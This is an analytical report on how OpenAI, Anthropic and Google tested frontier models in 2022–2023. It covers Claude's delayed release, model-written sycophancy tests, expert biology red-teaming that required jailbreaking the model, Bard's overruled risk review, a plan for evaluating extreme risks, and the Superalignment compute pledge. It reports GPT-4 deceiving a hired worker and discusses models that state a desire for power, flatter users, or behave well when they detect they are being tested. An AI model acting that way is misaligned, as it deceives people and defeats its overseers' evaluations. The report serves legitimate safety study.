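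The delay was therefore about ten to twelve months, compared with about seven between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. OpenAI spent those months getting a product ready, while Anthropic, at least at first, wasn't preparing to sell its model and could study it without a launch date.

In the essay, Anthropic said it wanted such a model because the most serious dangers might appear only in very capable systems, and because some safety methods work only on large models and so could not be developed on small ones. But building large models for safety research may also push rivals to build and sell theirs faster. Keeping Claude private let Anthropic do the research with less of that risk.

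Anthropic's researchers had a long time to study the model they had in 2022, but the company described it as only the first version of Claude, so what they learned may not have held for the model that customers got in March 2023.

### Was the delay a safety measure?

The best-known argument that it was comes from *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Helen Toner, a co-author, was then on OpenAI's board. The brief is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions that will make the sender lose something if it fails to keep its word. Any company can say it cares about safety, but outsiders have more reason to believe a company that gives something up. The brief describes four ways a signal can be costly.

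| Kind of signal | What the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A penalty for going back on a public commitment | Promising publicly to test models |
| Sunk costs | A price built in from the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | A price that falls due later | Continuing to verify how AI systems behave |
| Reducible costs | A price up front that the sender can later recover | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

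The brief counted the delay of Claude as an installment cost. It argued that by waiting until another company had a similarly capable product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. The comparison reflected badly on OpenAI, so Toner almost certainly did not make it to please her fellow directors.

In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei calls the decision to delay Claude's release "very commercially expensive" and says Anthropic feared that a release would start an arms race. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* estimates that the company then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI.

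However, neither he nor anyone else knew in 2022 how much the delay would cost. Until ChatGPT's success showed how many people wanted a chatbot, a company could have held one back without thinking it was giving up much revenue. A sacrifice that turns out larger than expected is weaker evidence of motive than one whose size was known in advance. CSET's brief allows for such cases, noting that signals can be inadvertently costly. Anthropic also explained the delay publicly only as it was ending, so for most of that year few outsiders could have drawn any conclusions from it.

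Anthropic may also have kept Claude off the market because it lacked the resources to release it. A public chatbot requires chips for every conversation and staff to support customers and watch for misuse. Anthropic had few people and needed help with chips. Google's investment, which the press put at $300 million for at least a tenth of the company, came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing, and Amodei told the senators that the relationship was mainly about hardware. Limited resources would explain why Anthropic put research first, but not why it tied the release, in its essay, to what other companies were selling.

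Anthropic also stood to gain in reputation from withholding Claude. TIME reported that many people concerned about AI safety saw the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim. A good reputation helps a small company recruit researchers who could earn more elsewhere. But this benefit came later and was uncertain, and a company seeking only attention would have done better to release the first impressive chatbot.

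Fear of a race was probably a reason for the delay, and perhaps the main one. Anthropic gave broadly the same account in March 2023, before it could know how the delay would look, and the timing of the release fits that account. The staff also seem to have been anxious in general. Roose (2023) spent several weeks at the company for *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* and found nervous energy at its headquarters before another release of Claude that summer.

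Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is poor evidence about its evaluation capacity. It shows that the company's leaders could hold back a working model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but they were responding to what rivals had on the market. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic no longer feared being first, and it released Claude within four months. There is no public record of a test result that led the company to hold Claude back in 2022 or to release it in March 2023.

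### Tests that a model writes

Anthropic had few people, and the crowdworker study had shown how expensive human testing was, so it had a strong reason to give some of the testing to its models. In March 2023 it listed "model-generated evaluations" among its methods and described the general aim as turning a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of good AI supervision.

A model can generate test questions, much as DeepMind's attacking model had generated small talk. To test for sycophancy, for example, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, a researcher asks a model for several hundred questions in which the user describes himself and then asks for an opinion. One might begin, "I'm a retired teacher and I have always thought homework was a waste of time", and ask whether schools should set it. A second version is identical, except that the teacher has always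 believed in homework.

Some of the questions will be useless because they repeat others or give away the answer. A second model can remove most of these, and people can read a sample of the rest to check that they test the trait. The researcher then puts the questions to each version of the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model changes its advice to suit the teacher in 40 of 400 pairs (10 per cent), and a larger one does so in 120 (30 per cent). She then has reason to suspect that sycophancy grows with size. RLHF may also contribute, because the people who rate answers often prefer to hear that they are right, so she could run the same 400 pairs on checkpoints with more and less of it.

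In its March essay, Anthropic listed sycophancy and a stated desire for power among the undesirable behaviours that developers had recently found in models. It also wrote that its work on AI-generated evaluations would not have been possible without earlier work on RLHF. That makes sense, because a model trained to follow instructions is much easier to use for generating evaluations than a base model.

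In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) told the Senate that Anthropic had developed evaluations for "precursors" of one of the most distant risks, the danger that autonomous systems might pose to humanity. He linked to the work on model-written tests and said that the company had also submitted its models to independent evaluators.

Model-written tests measure a model's answers to questions, which may not match what it does. A model may say it wants more power but never seek it, or say it doesn't and still lie to a worker on an odd-jobs site, as GPT-4 did. ARC's tests, which required the model to act, were slower but measured dangerous behavior more directly. Model-written tests also share a weakness with OpenAI's classifiers, because the same kind of model may write, check and answer the questions.

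Anthropic also used models in training, which saved labour in the same way as OpenAI's rule-based reward models. Its method, constitutional AI, starts with a list of written principles. One copy of the model judges whether another copy's replies agree with them, and the judgements become training data. Amodei told the senators that this substantially reduced the need for human moderators but did not remove it, and that writing down a principle "doesn't mean the model will follow" it.

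None of this helps much with evaluating weapons risks, because a model can't write a good question about a laboratory procedure it doesn't understand, so Anthropic had to hire experts for that work.

### More than 150 hours on biology

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on 26 July 2023, describes a project on biological weapons. The company said the work had taken place over the previous six months, so it began around late January, about seven weeks before Claude went on sale. Most of the project took place after Claude's release, and Anthropic published the results more than four months after that release, two weeks after Claude 2 came out.

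The method had three stages:

1. Biosecurity experts, some with decades of experience, worked out with Anthropic's staff what information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and how frequent a model's good answers would have to be.
2. The experts questioned the model at length. They learned how to talk to it and how to jailbreak it, and judged its answers.
3. The company developed quantitative evaluations of what the model could do. Its aim was to turn expert knowledge into automated tests that it could run again on later models.

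The first stage matters because a single alarming answer may be of little use to anyone. If a chatbot gives a beginner the wrong temperature for making cheese, he can see the milk curdle and ask again. If it gives him the wrong storage advice, he may not find out until somebody is ill. An expert can identify which steps in a procedure a beginner could repair by trial and error and which would stop him, so that evaluators can test the model on the steps that matter. Anthropic also noted that someone generally has to string together many accurate pieces of information to cause harm.

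The experts together spent more than 150 hours on this, or about six hours a week. That was probably at least as much as OpenAI had spent on biology. OpenAI's outside experts worked an estimated 500 to 2,000 hours across thirteen fields, which would be about 40 to 150 hours per field if divided evenly. They surely weren't, so this is only a rough guide. Anthropic studied one subject in depth by leaving others out. Amodei told the Senate that he suspected similar misuse was possible with computer attacks, chemistry and nuclear technology, but he reported no comparable study of any of them.

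The experts reached the model through a secure interface built for the project, without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic used on its public service, so they could ask dangerous questions at length without being cut off. But they still had to learn to jailbreak the model, so it seems to have kept at least part of its training to refuse. They must have spent some of the 150 hours getting around refusals, and may have missed abilities that a version without that training would have shown at once.

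### What the experts found

Anthropic reported that its models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed and useful knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied, but not in all of them. Larger models seemed more capable, and the company expected access to tools to increase their capabilities further. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone trying to misuse biology work faster than they could with the internet alone, and do things they otherwise couldn't. It judged both effects small in July 2023 but growing fairly fast, and thought the danger might become real in two to three years.

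Amodei had testified the day before that some steps in causing harm with biology depend on knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. The researchers had asked whether AI could supply that knowledge, and he said models could fill in some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably". This goes further than OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 saved time in collecting information that was already public.

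Anthropic didn't publish the questions, the scores or the number of experts, and it didn't say which versions of the model the experts had tested. It called the details highly sensitive, which is a fair reason to withhold them, because a list of the hard steps a chatbot can explain would be useful to people who want to do harm. But without those details, the conclusion rests on the word of the company and of experts it didn't name.

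The weakest part of the evidence is the comparison with the internet. Anthropic listed under future research an experiment measuring how much more a model sped someone up than a search engine did, which it called very important to run repeatedly. OpenAI's testers had at least made that comparison for GPT-4. Anthropic's statement that the effect was small but real was therefore probably the experts' judgement, and they were better placed to say whether an answer was correct than what a beginner could do with it.

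The forecast's period of two to three years from July 2023 runs to July 2026, and events in that period give it mixed support. The laboratory trial of summer 2025 found at most a modest benefit for beginners, but in the same year Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the danger with Claude Opus 4. The forecast was also about what would happen if nobody added safeguards, and by then the companies had added many.

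### Fixing the model while customers used it

Anthropic found that simple changes in training made the model better at distinguishing harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, so it produced fewer dangerous answers. It also added classifier-based filters to make it harder for someone to collect the many linked pieces of expert information an attack would need. In his testimony, Amodei mentioned safety systems to identify and disrupt users who broke the company's rules. All of these measures were in use on the public model by late July.

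Amodei said that Anthropic had introduced these measures after discovering the risk. Anthropic has not dated any of them, but the experts had been working for about seven weeks when Claude was released, so the first customers probably had a version without some of the measures. Anthropic was selling Claude while experts were still finding out what it could do, and it had published no level of danger at which it would stop selling the model. It could argue that a model with small effects was safe enough to sell, and it had written on 8 March that it did not believe the systems then available posed an imminent concern.

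A small group carried out the project. Its leader, a former British government official on Anthropic's technical staff, worked outside the company's six safety-related teams. In July the company was recruiting researchers for a new team to continue the work. It said it had ended the project with more experiments to run than it had at the start.

### Amodei at the Senate

Amodei testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, four days after the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. He repeated the main finding about biology and said that Anthropic had briefed several US officials, all of whom found the results "disquieting". The company was also trying out a process for telling other AI companies about such risks and how to reduce them.

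He had an interest in being believed. A chief executive who warns of danger and describes his own precautions makes his company look responsible, and strict rules may be easier for an established company to meet than for a new one. But he was also admitting that his own product showed early signs of being useful for mass murder. The officials' reaction shows that they took the briefing seriously, but not that the forecast was right.

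The most useful part of Dario Amodei's testimony for judging the companies' evaluation capacity was about the limits of testing. He told the subcommittee that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy and that it was hard to detect everything bad a model could do without first releasing it widely, "which is what creates the risk". Microsoft had just had that experience with Bing. Later in the hearing, he said that any regulation would be a rubber stamp if nobody could measure the risks.

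He asked Congress to require tests at regular points during training, and to let companies release only models that met a set standard. He accepted that this might slow the industry substantially. Anthropic had not yet published such a standard for itself. In March it had promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an outside organisation evaluate them. It published the first version of those commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

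## Google DeepMind and Google up to mid-2023

OpenAI and Anthropic each built, tested and sold their own models, but Google had two large AI research groups that worked separately until April 2023. DeepMind, in London, had built a chatbot called Sparrow and automated adversarial testing of its Gopher language model, but it had not released a chatbot. Bard, which Google opened to the public in March 2023, was developed outside DeepMind and ran on a Google language model called LaMDA. DeepMind's published research is therefore poor evidence of how Google tested Bard.

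### The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain

*Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that people at Google tended to see DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products. DeepMind was best known for AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google Research, which included the Brain team, had invented the transformer, the design behind both Bard and ChatGPT.

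On 20 April 2023 Google merged Brain into DeepMind and put Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, in charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Pichai, the head of Google, presented the merger as a way to make faster progress and build more capable systems more safely. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) also promised a scientific board to oversee the unit's research. Neither man announced a group to test models for danger.

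Google's Responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research, under senior vice-president James Manyika. A year later, in April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving them into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. Until then, the teams had some of the independence that Shevlane and colleagues recommended for safety evaluators, but were probably less likely to see an early version of a model in time to change it.

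### Safety and ethics staff

Much of what outsiders know about Google's ethics staff comes from a Bloomberg investigation that ran in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The reporters spoke to 18 current and former employees, read internal documents, and described a responsible innovation group, led by Jen Gennai, whose job was to uphold the company's AI Principles, and a separate responsible AI team.

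Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led its research on ethical AI, in a dispute about fairness research, and then reorganised its responsible AI team. In 2021 it pledged to double the number of people studying AI ethics. In January 2023 the responsible AI team lost at least three members in layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Bloomberg did not report the size of either group, so it is hard to tell how much the layoffs mattered or whether Google kept its pledge.

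DeepMind's safety and ethics staff are harder to count. The best evidence is the names on its papers, such as the nine people named on the Gopher study. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., May 2023) lists 21 authors, ten of whom worked at Google DeepMind at the time. Those ten may range from people who worked full-time on evaluation to people who wrote a few paragraphs.

### How Google tested Bard

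Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, at first only for selected "trusted testers", Fortune reported. A promotional video showed it giving a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. *Google CEO Wants Employees To Fix Problematic Bard AI Chatbot* (Rowe, 2023) reported that the following week Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each trying it. Business Insider reported that testers were sending in feedback on the quality, safety and "groundedness" of Bard's answers (whether a reliable source supports them).

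By the time Bard opened to the public on 21 March, about 80,000 employees had tried it, and Google had invited 10,000 trusted testers from various backgrounds. Both figures come from Pichai's memo to staff, as described in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023). There is no record of how many employees spent even two hours on the chatbot, but if all 80,000 had, the total would be 160,000 hours, at least 80 times as many as OpenAI's outside experts spent on GPT-4. Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, most of these testers could spot everyday faults but could not judge whether the chatbot had dangerous expertise.

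Google also had smaller groups deliberately look for faults. *멈추지 않는 바드의 발전* (Manyika, 2023), a post on Google's Korean blog, describes an internal red team of product experts and social scientists who stress-tested Bard for errors, unfairness and possible harm. Before the release, hundreds of staff also volunteered to try to break Google's policies, according to the company's *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI*. Testing showed that Bard could sound like a person, so Google restricted Bard's use of sentences beginning with "I".

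*Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), Google's launch post, announced a limit on the number of exchanges in a conversation. Microsoft had imposed a similar limit on Bing only after long conversations went wrong in public, so Google may have learned from that mistake. Google also opened Bard gradually, starting with people in the United States and Britain who signed up.

In these accounts, Google did not mention testers with weapons expertise or any test of how much Bard could help an attacker. That may have seemed reasonable for a chatbot that ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, but the published accounts don't show whether Google considered such tests and decided against them.

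### Staff objections to Bard

Some employees who tried Bard before its release thought it was far from ready. One worker called the chatbot "a pathological liar", according to screenshots that Bloomberg saw. Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on how to land a plane that would lead to a crash. In February someone posted a message in an internal group asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

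Google's approach to risk changed after ChatGPT came out. Its leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, and that month Gennai told her group that they might have to compromise to release products faster. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Gennai said child safety still had to reach 100 per cent, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness (reducing bias) at launch. Google therefore had numerical standards for release, which OpenAI never published for GPT-4, but staff could not rely on those standards staying the same when a competitor got ahead.

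In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. According to her, they decided to go ahead with "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

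Gennai confirmed in her reply that Google's reviewers put their concerns in writing and that the company released the chatbot anyway. She and Bloomberg's sources disagree about who made the decision. In both accounts, the reviewers could recommend a delay but not impose one, and the leaders who decided came from product, research and business.

The decision may not have been reckless. Google's leaders limited the launch, and some employees thought that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The reviewers' document is not public, so outsiders don't know whether the reviewers feared dangerous advice, biased answers or something else. Most of the objections that Bloomberg quoted were about false or useless answers. These objections are evidence that Google's staff could spot an unreliable product, but they don't show whether staff could have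 spotted a model that would reliably help criminals.

Two employees also said that ethics reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions included Google Cloud products and research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics. Google spokesman Brian Gabriel told Bloomberg that the company was continuing to invest in the teams that applied its AI Principles. In its mid-2023 update, Google described its ethics review process as "scalable and repeatable" and said it applied the process to generative AI. Both accounts could be true, since a well-designed review process can still be voluntary for most teams.

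### What Google tested in PaLM 2

Bard soon moved to a better model, PaLM 2, which Google announced on 10 May 2023. *Google Research at I/O 2023* (Manyika and Dean, 2023) presented PaLM 2 as part of the work of the Google Research community. According to Google's *Introducing PaLM 2*, developers could sign up to use the model the same day. That was less than three weeks after the merger, too soon for the merger to have changed much about how Google tested the model.

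Google's technical report on PaLM 2 describes tests that compared the model with its predecessor, PaLM, on language exams written for people and on academic benchmarks of understanding and reasoning (He, 2023). Google's summary page, *PaLM 2*, names some of these tests, including WinoGrande, a set of puzzles that need common sense to work out what a sentence refers to, and XSum, a test of summarising news articles.

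Google's safety tests covered toxic language and social bias connected with words about identity. Google ran them in the settings where customers would use the model, such as conversation, translation and answering questions, and developed new tests for some of these. A translation test could catch a fault that a chat test would miss, since a model might be polite in conversation but add an insult when translating a neutral sentence about immigrants.

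Google's summary of the PaLM 2 evaluations does not cover weapons, attacks on computer systems or the ability to act without human help, which OpenAI had addressed in GPT-4's system card two months earlier. Google says in the summary that it examined the model's "downstream uses", which could include some testing of this kind, but it gives no results.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored ten developers on how much they disclosed, allows a rough comparison. Its seven questions about risk included whether the developer had described and demonstrated the model's risks, whether it had rigorously evaluated intentional harm, such as fraud, by the time of release, and whether third parties had evaluated the risks. PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 each scored two out of seven (29 per cent), while GPT-4 scored four (57 per cent).

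The index measured what companies had made public, so a company that tested thoroughly but disclosed little would score badly. Anthropic, for example, had spent more than 150 hours of experts' time on biology by then and still scored no higher than Google. PaLM 2's low score is good evidence that customers couldn't find out how much testing Google had done, but only weak evidence that Google had done little.

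### A plan for testing extreme risks

Two weeks after Google announced PaLM 2, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and noted that very few existing evaluations were designed to test for it.

The paper by Shevlane and colleagues had 11 authors from outside Google DeepMind, including Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Paul Christiano of ARC. Kokotajlo was the OpenAI researcher who later described the test of GPT-4 in India. The shared authorship suggests that some staff at rival companies agreed on what to look for, but it did not commit any of the companies to doing so. The field was also small and new. In their acknowledgements, Shevlane and colleagues thanked participants in a one-day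 workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations, held in February 2023, the month before GPT-4 came out.

They listed nine dangerous capabilities. The last column of the table below gives the closest match for each among the tests Google DeepMind ran on its Gemini 1.0 models in January 2024.

| Capability | What a model with it could do | Closest area of the 2024 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find a weakness in a system, exploit it and avoid detection | Cyber-security |
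| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep track of what to hide | Persuasion and deception |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Talk people into things they would not otherwise do | Persuasion and deception |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain influence among many competing actors | No area of its own |
| Weapons acquisition | Give usable instructions for building a weapon | Tests still in development |
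| Long-horizon planning | Carry out a plan with many steps and adapt when something goes wrong | No area of its own |
| AI development | Build new AI systems or make existing ones more dangerous | No area of its own |
| Situational awareness | Know whether it is being tested or is in real use | Self-reasoning |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its computer, earn money and run copies of itself | Self-proliferation |

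A model doesn't need all nine capabilities to be dangerous, because a user or a hired worker can supply what it lacks. GPT-4, for example, hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or badly aligned. The developer would then have to show that its controls were very strong, rather than argue that misuse was unlikely.

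### From a test result to a decision

The paper's main contribution was to connect evaluations to decisions, starting before training. A developer planning a large model would first test smaller ones and try to forecast what the large one could do. In a hypothetical example, models with 10, 20 and 40 billion parameters solve 5, 10 and 20 per cent of a set of hacking problems. If the pattern continues, a model with 80 billion parameters should solve about 40 per cent. A company that considered 30 per cent too dangerous would have a reason to delay the training run, change its methods or train a smaller model.

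Once training began, the developer would repeat the tests at regular intervals and pause if the results were worrying enough. Before release, the developer's own evaluators, outside researchers and independent auditors would test the model. Based on their results, the developer might decide against release, or it might offer the model to fewer people, forbid certain uses, or withhold tools such as web browsing. After release, it would monitor how people used the model and test significant updates before launching them.

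Google's decision on Bard resembled the kind of response these standards describe, since its leaders limited the launch in response to a worrying evaluation. But Shevlane and colleagues wanted more outside scrutiny than Bard received. They suggested that, before release, developers share their risk assessments and their reasons for thinking the release safe with auditors, researchers, regulators or the public. They also proposed that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum time for testing, including outsiders' time with the model. The public learned of Bard's risk evaluation through a leak, about a month after the release.

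Developers would also report alarming results to one another and to regulators, so that others could avoid training similar models. They would protect dangerous models from theft and misuse by staff, outsiders and the model itself. One measure was to require two people to approve any change to the systems that train or run the model, so that a dishonest engineer could not make a change alone.

### What the tests could miss

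Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that their plan had limits. Some dangers depend on factors outside the model, such as the tools that other people will build for it later. Evaluators may overlook ways a model could do harm. A capability may also appear suddenly at a larger size. In the hacking example, the model with 80 billion parameters might solve 70 per cent of the problems when its developer had forecast 40 per cent.

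Evaluators may also miss what a model can already do. Researchers found only many months after GPT-3's release that it performed much better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step, so any test in those months would have underestimated it. A model with enough situational awareness might even behave well because it detected that it was being tested.

Evaluations could cause harm. Questions that test a model's knowledge of weapons are also good data for training a model on that subject. Publishing an impressive result could alert rivals to a coming product and push them to spend less time on safety, a danger similar to the "acceleration risk" OpenAI had studied before releasing GPT-4. If developers train models on the tests, the scores improve without the models becoming safer. The paper compared a company doing this deliberately to Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests.

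These hazards give developers legitimate reasons for secrecy, which conflict with the paper's call for transparency. As a compromise, the paper suggests that companies promptly share serious alignment problems with each other but report a dangerous capability only when it passes a high threshold. A company could follow this advice and still publish very little, so outsiders would find it hard to tell caution from a lack of testing.

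### When Google DeepMind published results

In May 2023 Google DeepMind had a plan for testing extreme risks but had published no results. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, the company's announcement of a paper on such testing, Shevlane (2023) wrote that "important early work" was already underway at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The paper has one example from the company, a game called Make-me-say, in which a language model had to get a person to say a particular word without the person knowing about the game. If the word were "umbrella", the model might ask about the weather and then about what the person had forgotten to bring to work.

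A game like this can measure one kind of manipulation safely, and it is easy to score because the person either says the word or doesn't. But getting someone to say "umbrella" is very different from persuading them to hand over their savings. The paper did not report a success rate for any model or name the models that played. ARC's work on GPT-4 was equally hard to check in some respects, but OpenAI had at least published its outcome.

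Google DeepMind published its first detailed results in March 2024, ten months after the plan. Mary Phuong, who had led the Make-me-say project, was the first author and Toby Shevlane the last. The team tested the Gemini 1.0 models, which Google released in December 2023, in four areas: persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. They found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

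The team also hired eight forecasters with outstanding records to make predictions, in particular about when later models would reach certain thresholds in the tests. OpenAI had instead used forecasters to predict how its release would affect rivals. If forecasters expected a model to reach a threshold within a year, for example, Google DeepMind would know to prepare stronger protections before training the next model instead of after.

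The tests took place in January 2024, too late to inform the December release. They were a pilot, meant partly to prepare for later models, and a negative result gave some reassurance about a model already in use. But Shevlane and colleagues had recommended testing before training, during training and before release, and these tests came too late for all three for the first Gemini models. Google may have run other tests in time.

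The four areas also left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which the team was still developing evaluations. OpenAI's outside experts had tested GPT-4 on these subjects in 2022 or early 2023, and Anthropic had reported on biology in July 2023. On autonomy, Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests came about a year after ARC's.

When the results came out, Google DeepMind had no public rule on what it would do if a model reached a dangerous level. It published one, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024.

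## Compute for safety work, from GPT-4's training to the 20 per cent pledge of July 2023

"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a May 2023 paper that Google DeepMind researchers helped to write, sets out a testing plan that needs chips at every stage, starting with trial models much smaller than the one a company means to build. Companies also need those chips to train their next model and to answer customers. None of the three companies appears to have published a compute budget for evaluation in early 2023, so outsiders can only estimate what the testing cost and whether a shortage of chips held it back.

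In GPT-4's credits, OpenAI listed two people under "deployment compute" and two under "compute allocation support", but it had no heading for evaluation compute. It credited ten people with "model-graded evaluation infrastructure", the software that lets one model grade another's answers. Evaluation therefore used some chips, which may have come out of a general research budget. Anthropic's cost estimate for its crowdworker study combined computing with engineers' time. Google's accounts of how it tested Bard include the number of people involved but not the number of chips.

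Running a model for testers to question takes far less compute than repeatedly fine-tuning it to uncover hidden capabilities. Safety research, which may involve training new models, can use as much compute as a company allocates to it.

### What fifty experts' questions would cost

If 50 experts each spent 20 hours with GPT-4 and had 60 exchanges an hour, each 1,000 tokens long, they would use 60 million tokens over 1,000 hours and 60,000 exchanges. (A token is a piece of a word, and 1,000 tokens make about 750 words.) OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023), archived three days after GPT-4's release, lists a price of $0.06 for every 1,000 tokens the model wrote, so this would cost $3,600.

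This figure is too low, because a chat model usually has to process the whole conversation again before each reply. If every conversation has eight exchanges, which about fills the standard GPT-4's context window, the model reprocesses 3,500 tokens on average before each reply. Customers paid $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens, so this adds $6,300 and brings the total to $9,900. At $100 an hour, the experts' fees would be $100,000, about ten times as much.

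OpenAI's price may not match its costs, so it helps to count operations as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). It based this estimate on the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels it low-precision.

As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. GPT-4's size is secret, but if it used a trillion parameters for each token, the experts' 270 million tokens, including the rereading, would take 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about one part in 39,000 of the training run. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the training took 90 to 100 days. The same machines could therefore have answered all the experts' questions in about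 three and a half minutes. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, the work would have taken only about half an hour.

### Keeping a private version running

Answering the experts' questions cost little, but an unreleased version also has to stay in the chips' memory between questions. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, running them for six months would cost $216,000, more than the experts' fees. Each further version available at the same time would need another 25 chips.

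This gives a company a reason to offer testers only a few versions, and to switch them off between sessions. But 25 chips are very few for a company that can train a model like GPT-4. Engineers also had to set up each version, fix it when it broke and collect the results. Their time and the company's willingness to give outsiders access probably limited interactive testing more than chips did. A shortage of chips would be a particularly poor explanation for why ARC never got the final version, since OpenAI was preparing to run that version for the public.

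### Where chips do run short

The argument is weaker for large automated tests, which OpenAI repeated on successive checkpoints. A reliable score requires several answers to each prompt, and grading also uses compute because a GPT-4 classifier has to read each answer and the rubric.

Fine-tuning is harder still. It takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, because it also has to calculate how to adjust each parameter. With common methods it can also take up to about eight times the memory, so the 25 chips become up to about 200 that must work together. One run takes fairly little compute, but a tester who wants to know what a model could do with better training has to repeat it with different data and settings for each skill.

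The table below uses invented workloads and the same assumption of a trillion parameters.

| Use | Workload | Operations | Share of GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' questions | 60,000 exchanges, with rereading | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.003% |
| Automated tests | 10,000 prompts answered five times by each of 50 checkpoints, with 1,000 tokens per reply and 2,000 to mark it | 1.5 × 10²² | 0.07% |
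| Fine-tuning for hidden skills | Ten skills, ten attempts at each, 300 million tokens per attempt | 1.8 × 10²³ | 0.9% |

At launch prices, the automated tests would cost about $300,000, thirty times as much as the experts' questions. The fine-tuning would take nearly 1 per cent of the compute used for the company's largest model, and someone would have to approve it while other teams wanted the same chips. But ARC could not try even one run, so lack of compute can't fully explain why it did no fine-tuning.

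### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company gave the team four years to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a large amount of compute, but the terms were unclear from the start.

In the subheading of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the new team. In the main text, OpenAI said it would provide the compute over the next four years and described the purpose more broadly, as aligning superintelligence. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that many other teams would contribute. Leike gave both versions in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), saying that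 the compute would go to "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023, the pledge amounted to 2,000 chips. If it had 100,000 two years later, those 2,000 would be only 2 per cent of the total. Many people understood the pledge to be much larger. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Leike on the 80,000 Hours podcast a few weeks later, said the project would get more than 20 per cent of OpenAI's computational resources. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike had posted that 20 per cent of compute was "not a small amount".

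The pledged compute was for research, and OpenAI said the new team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of compute. Leike told Filan that a company can add automated researchers by buying more chips, which is much faster than hiring people. This explains why a team of a few dozen people might need a fifth of a company's chips, while the fifty experts who tested GPT-4 needed almost none.

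Some of the research could have helped evaluators. The team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them. Leike also wanted to measure how well a model could lie or copy its own weights elsewhere on the internet, which is close to what ARC had tested. But he needed these measurements to decide when it was safe to hand research over to a model, and none of the plans committed OpenAI to testing its next product more thoroughly.

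### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and the company reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

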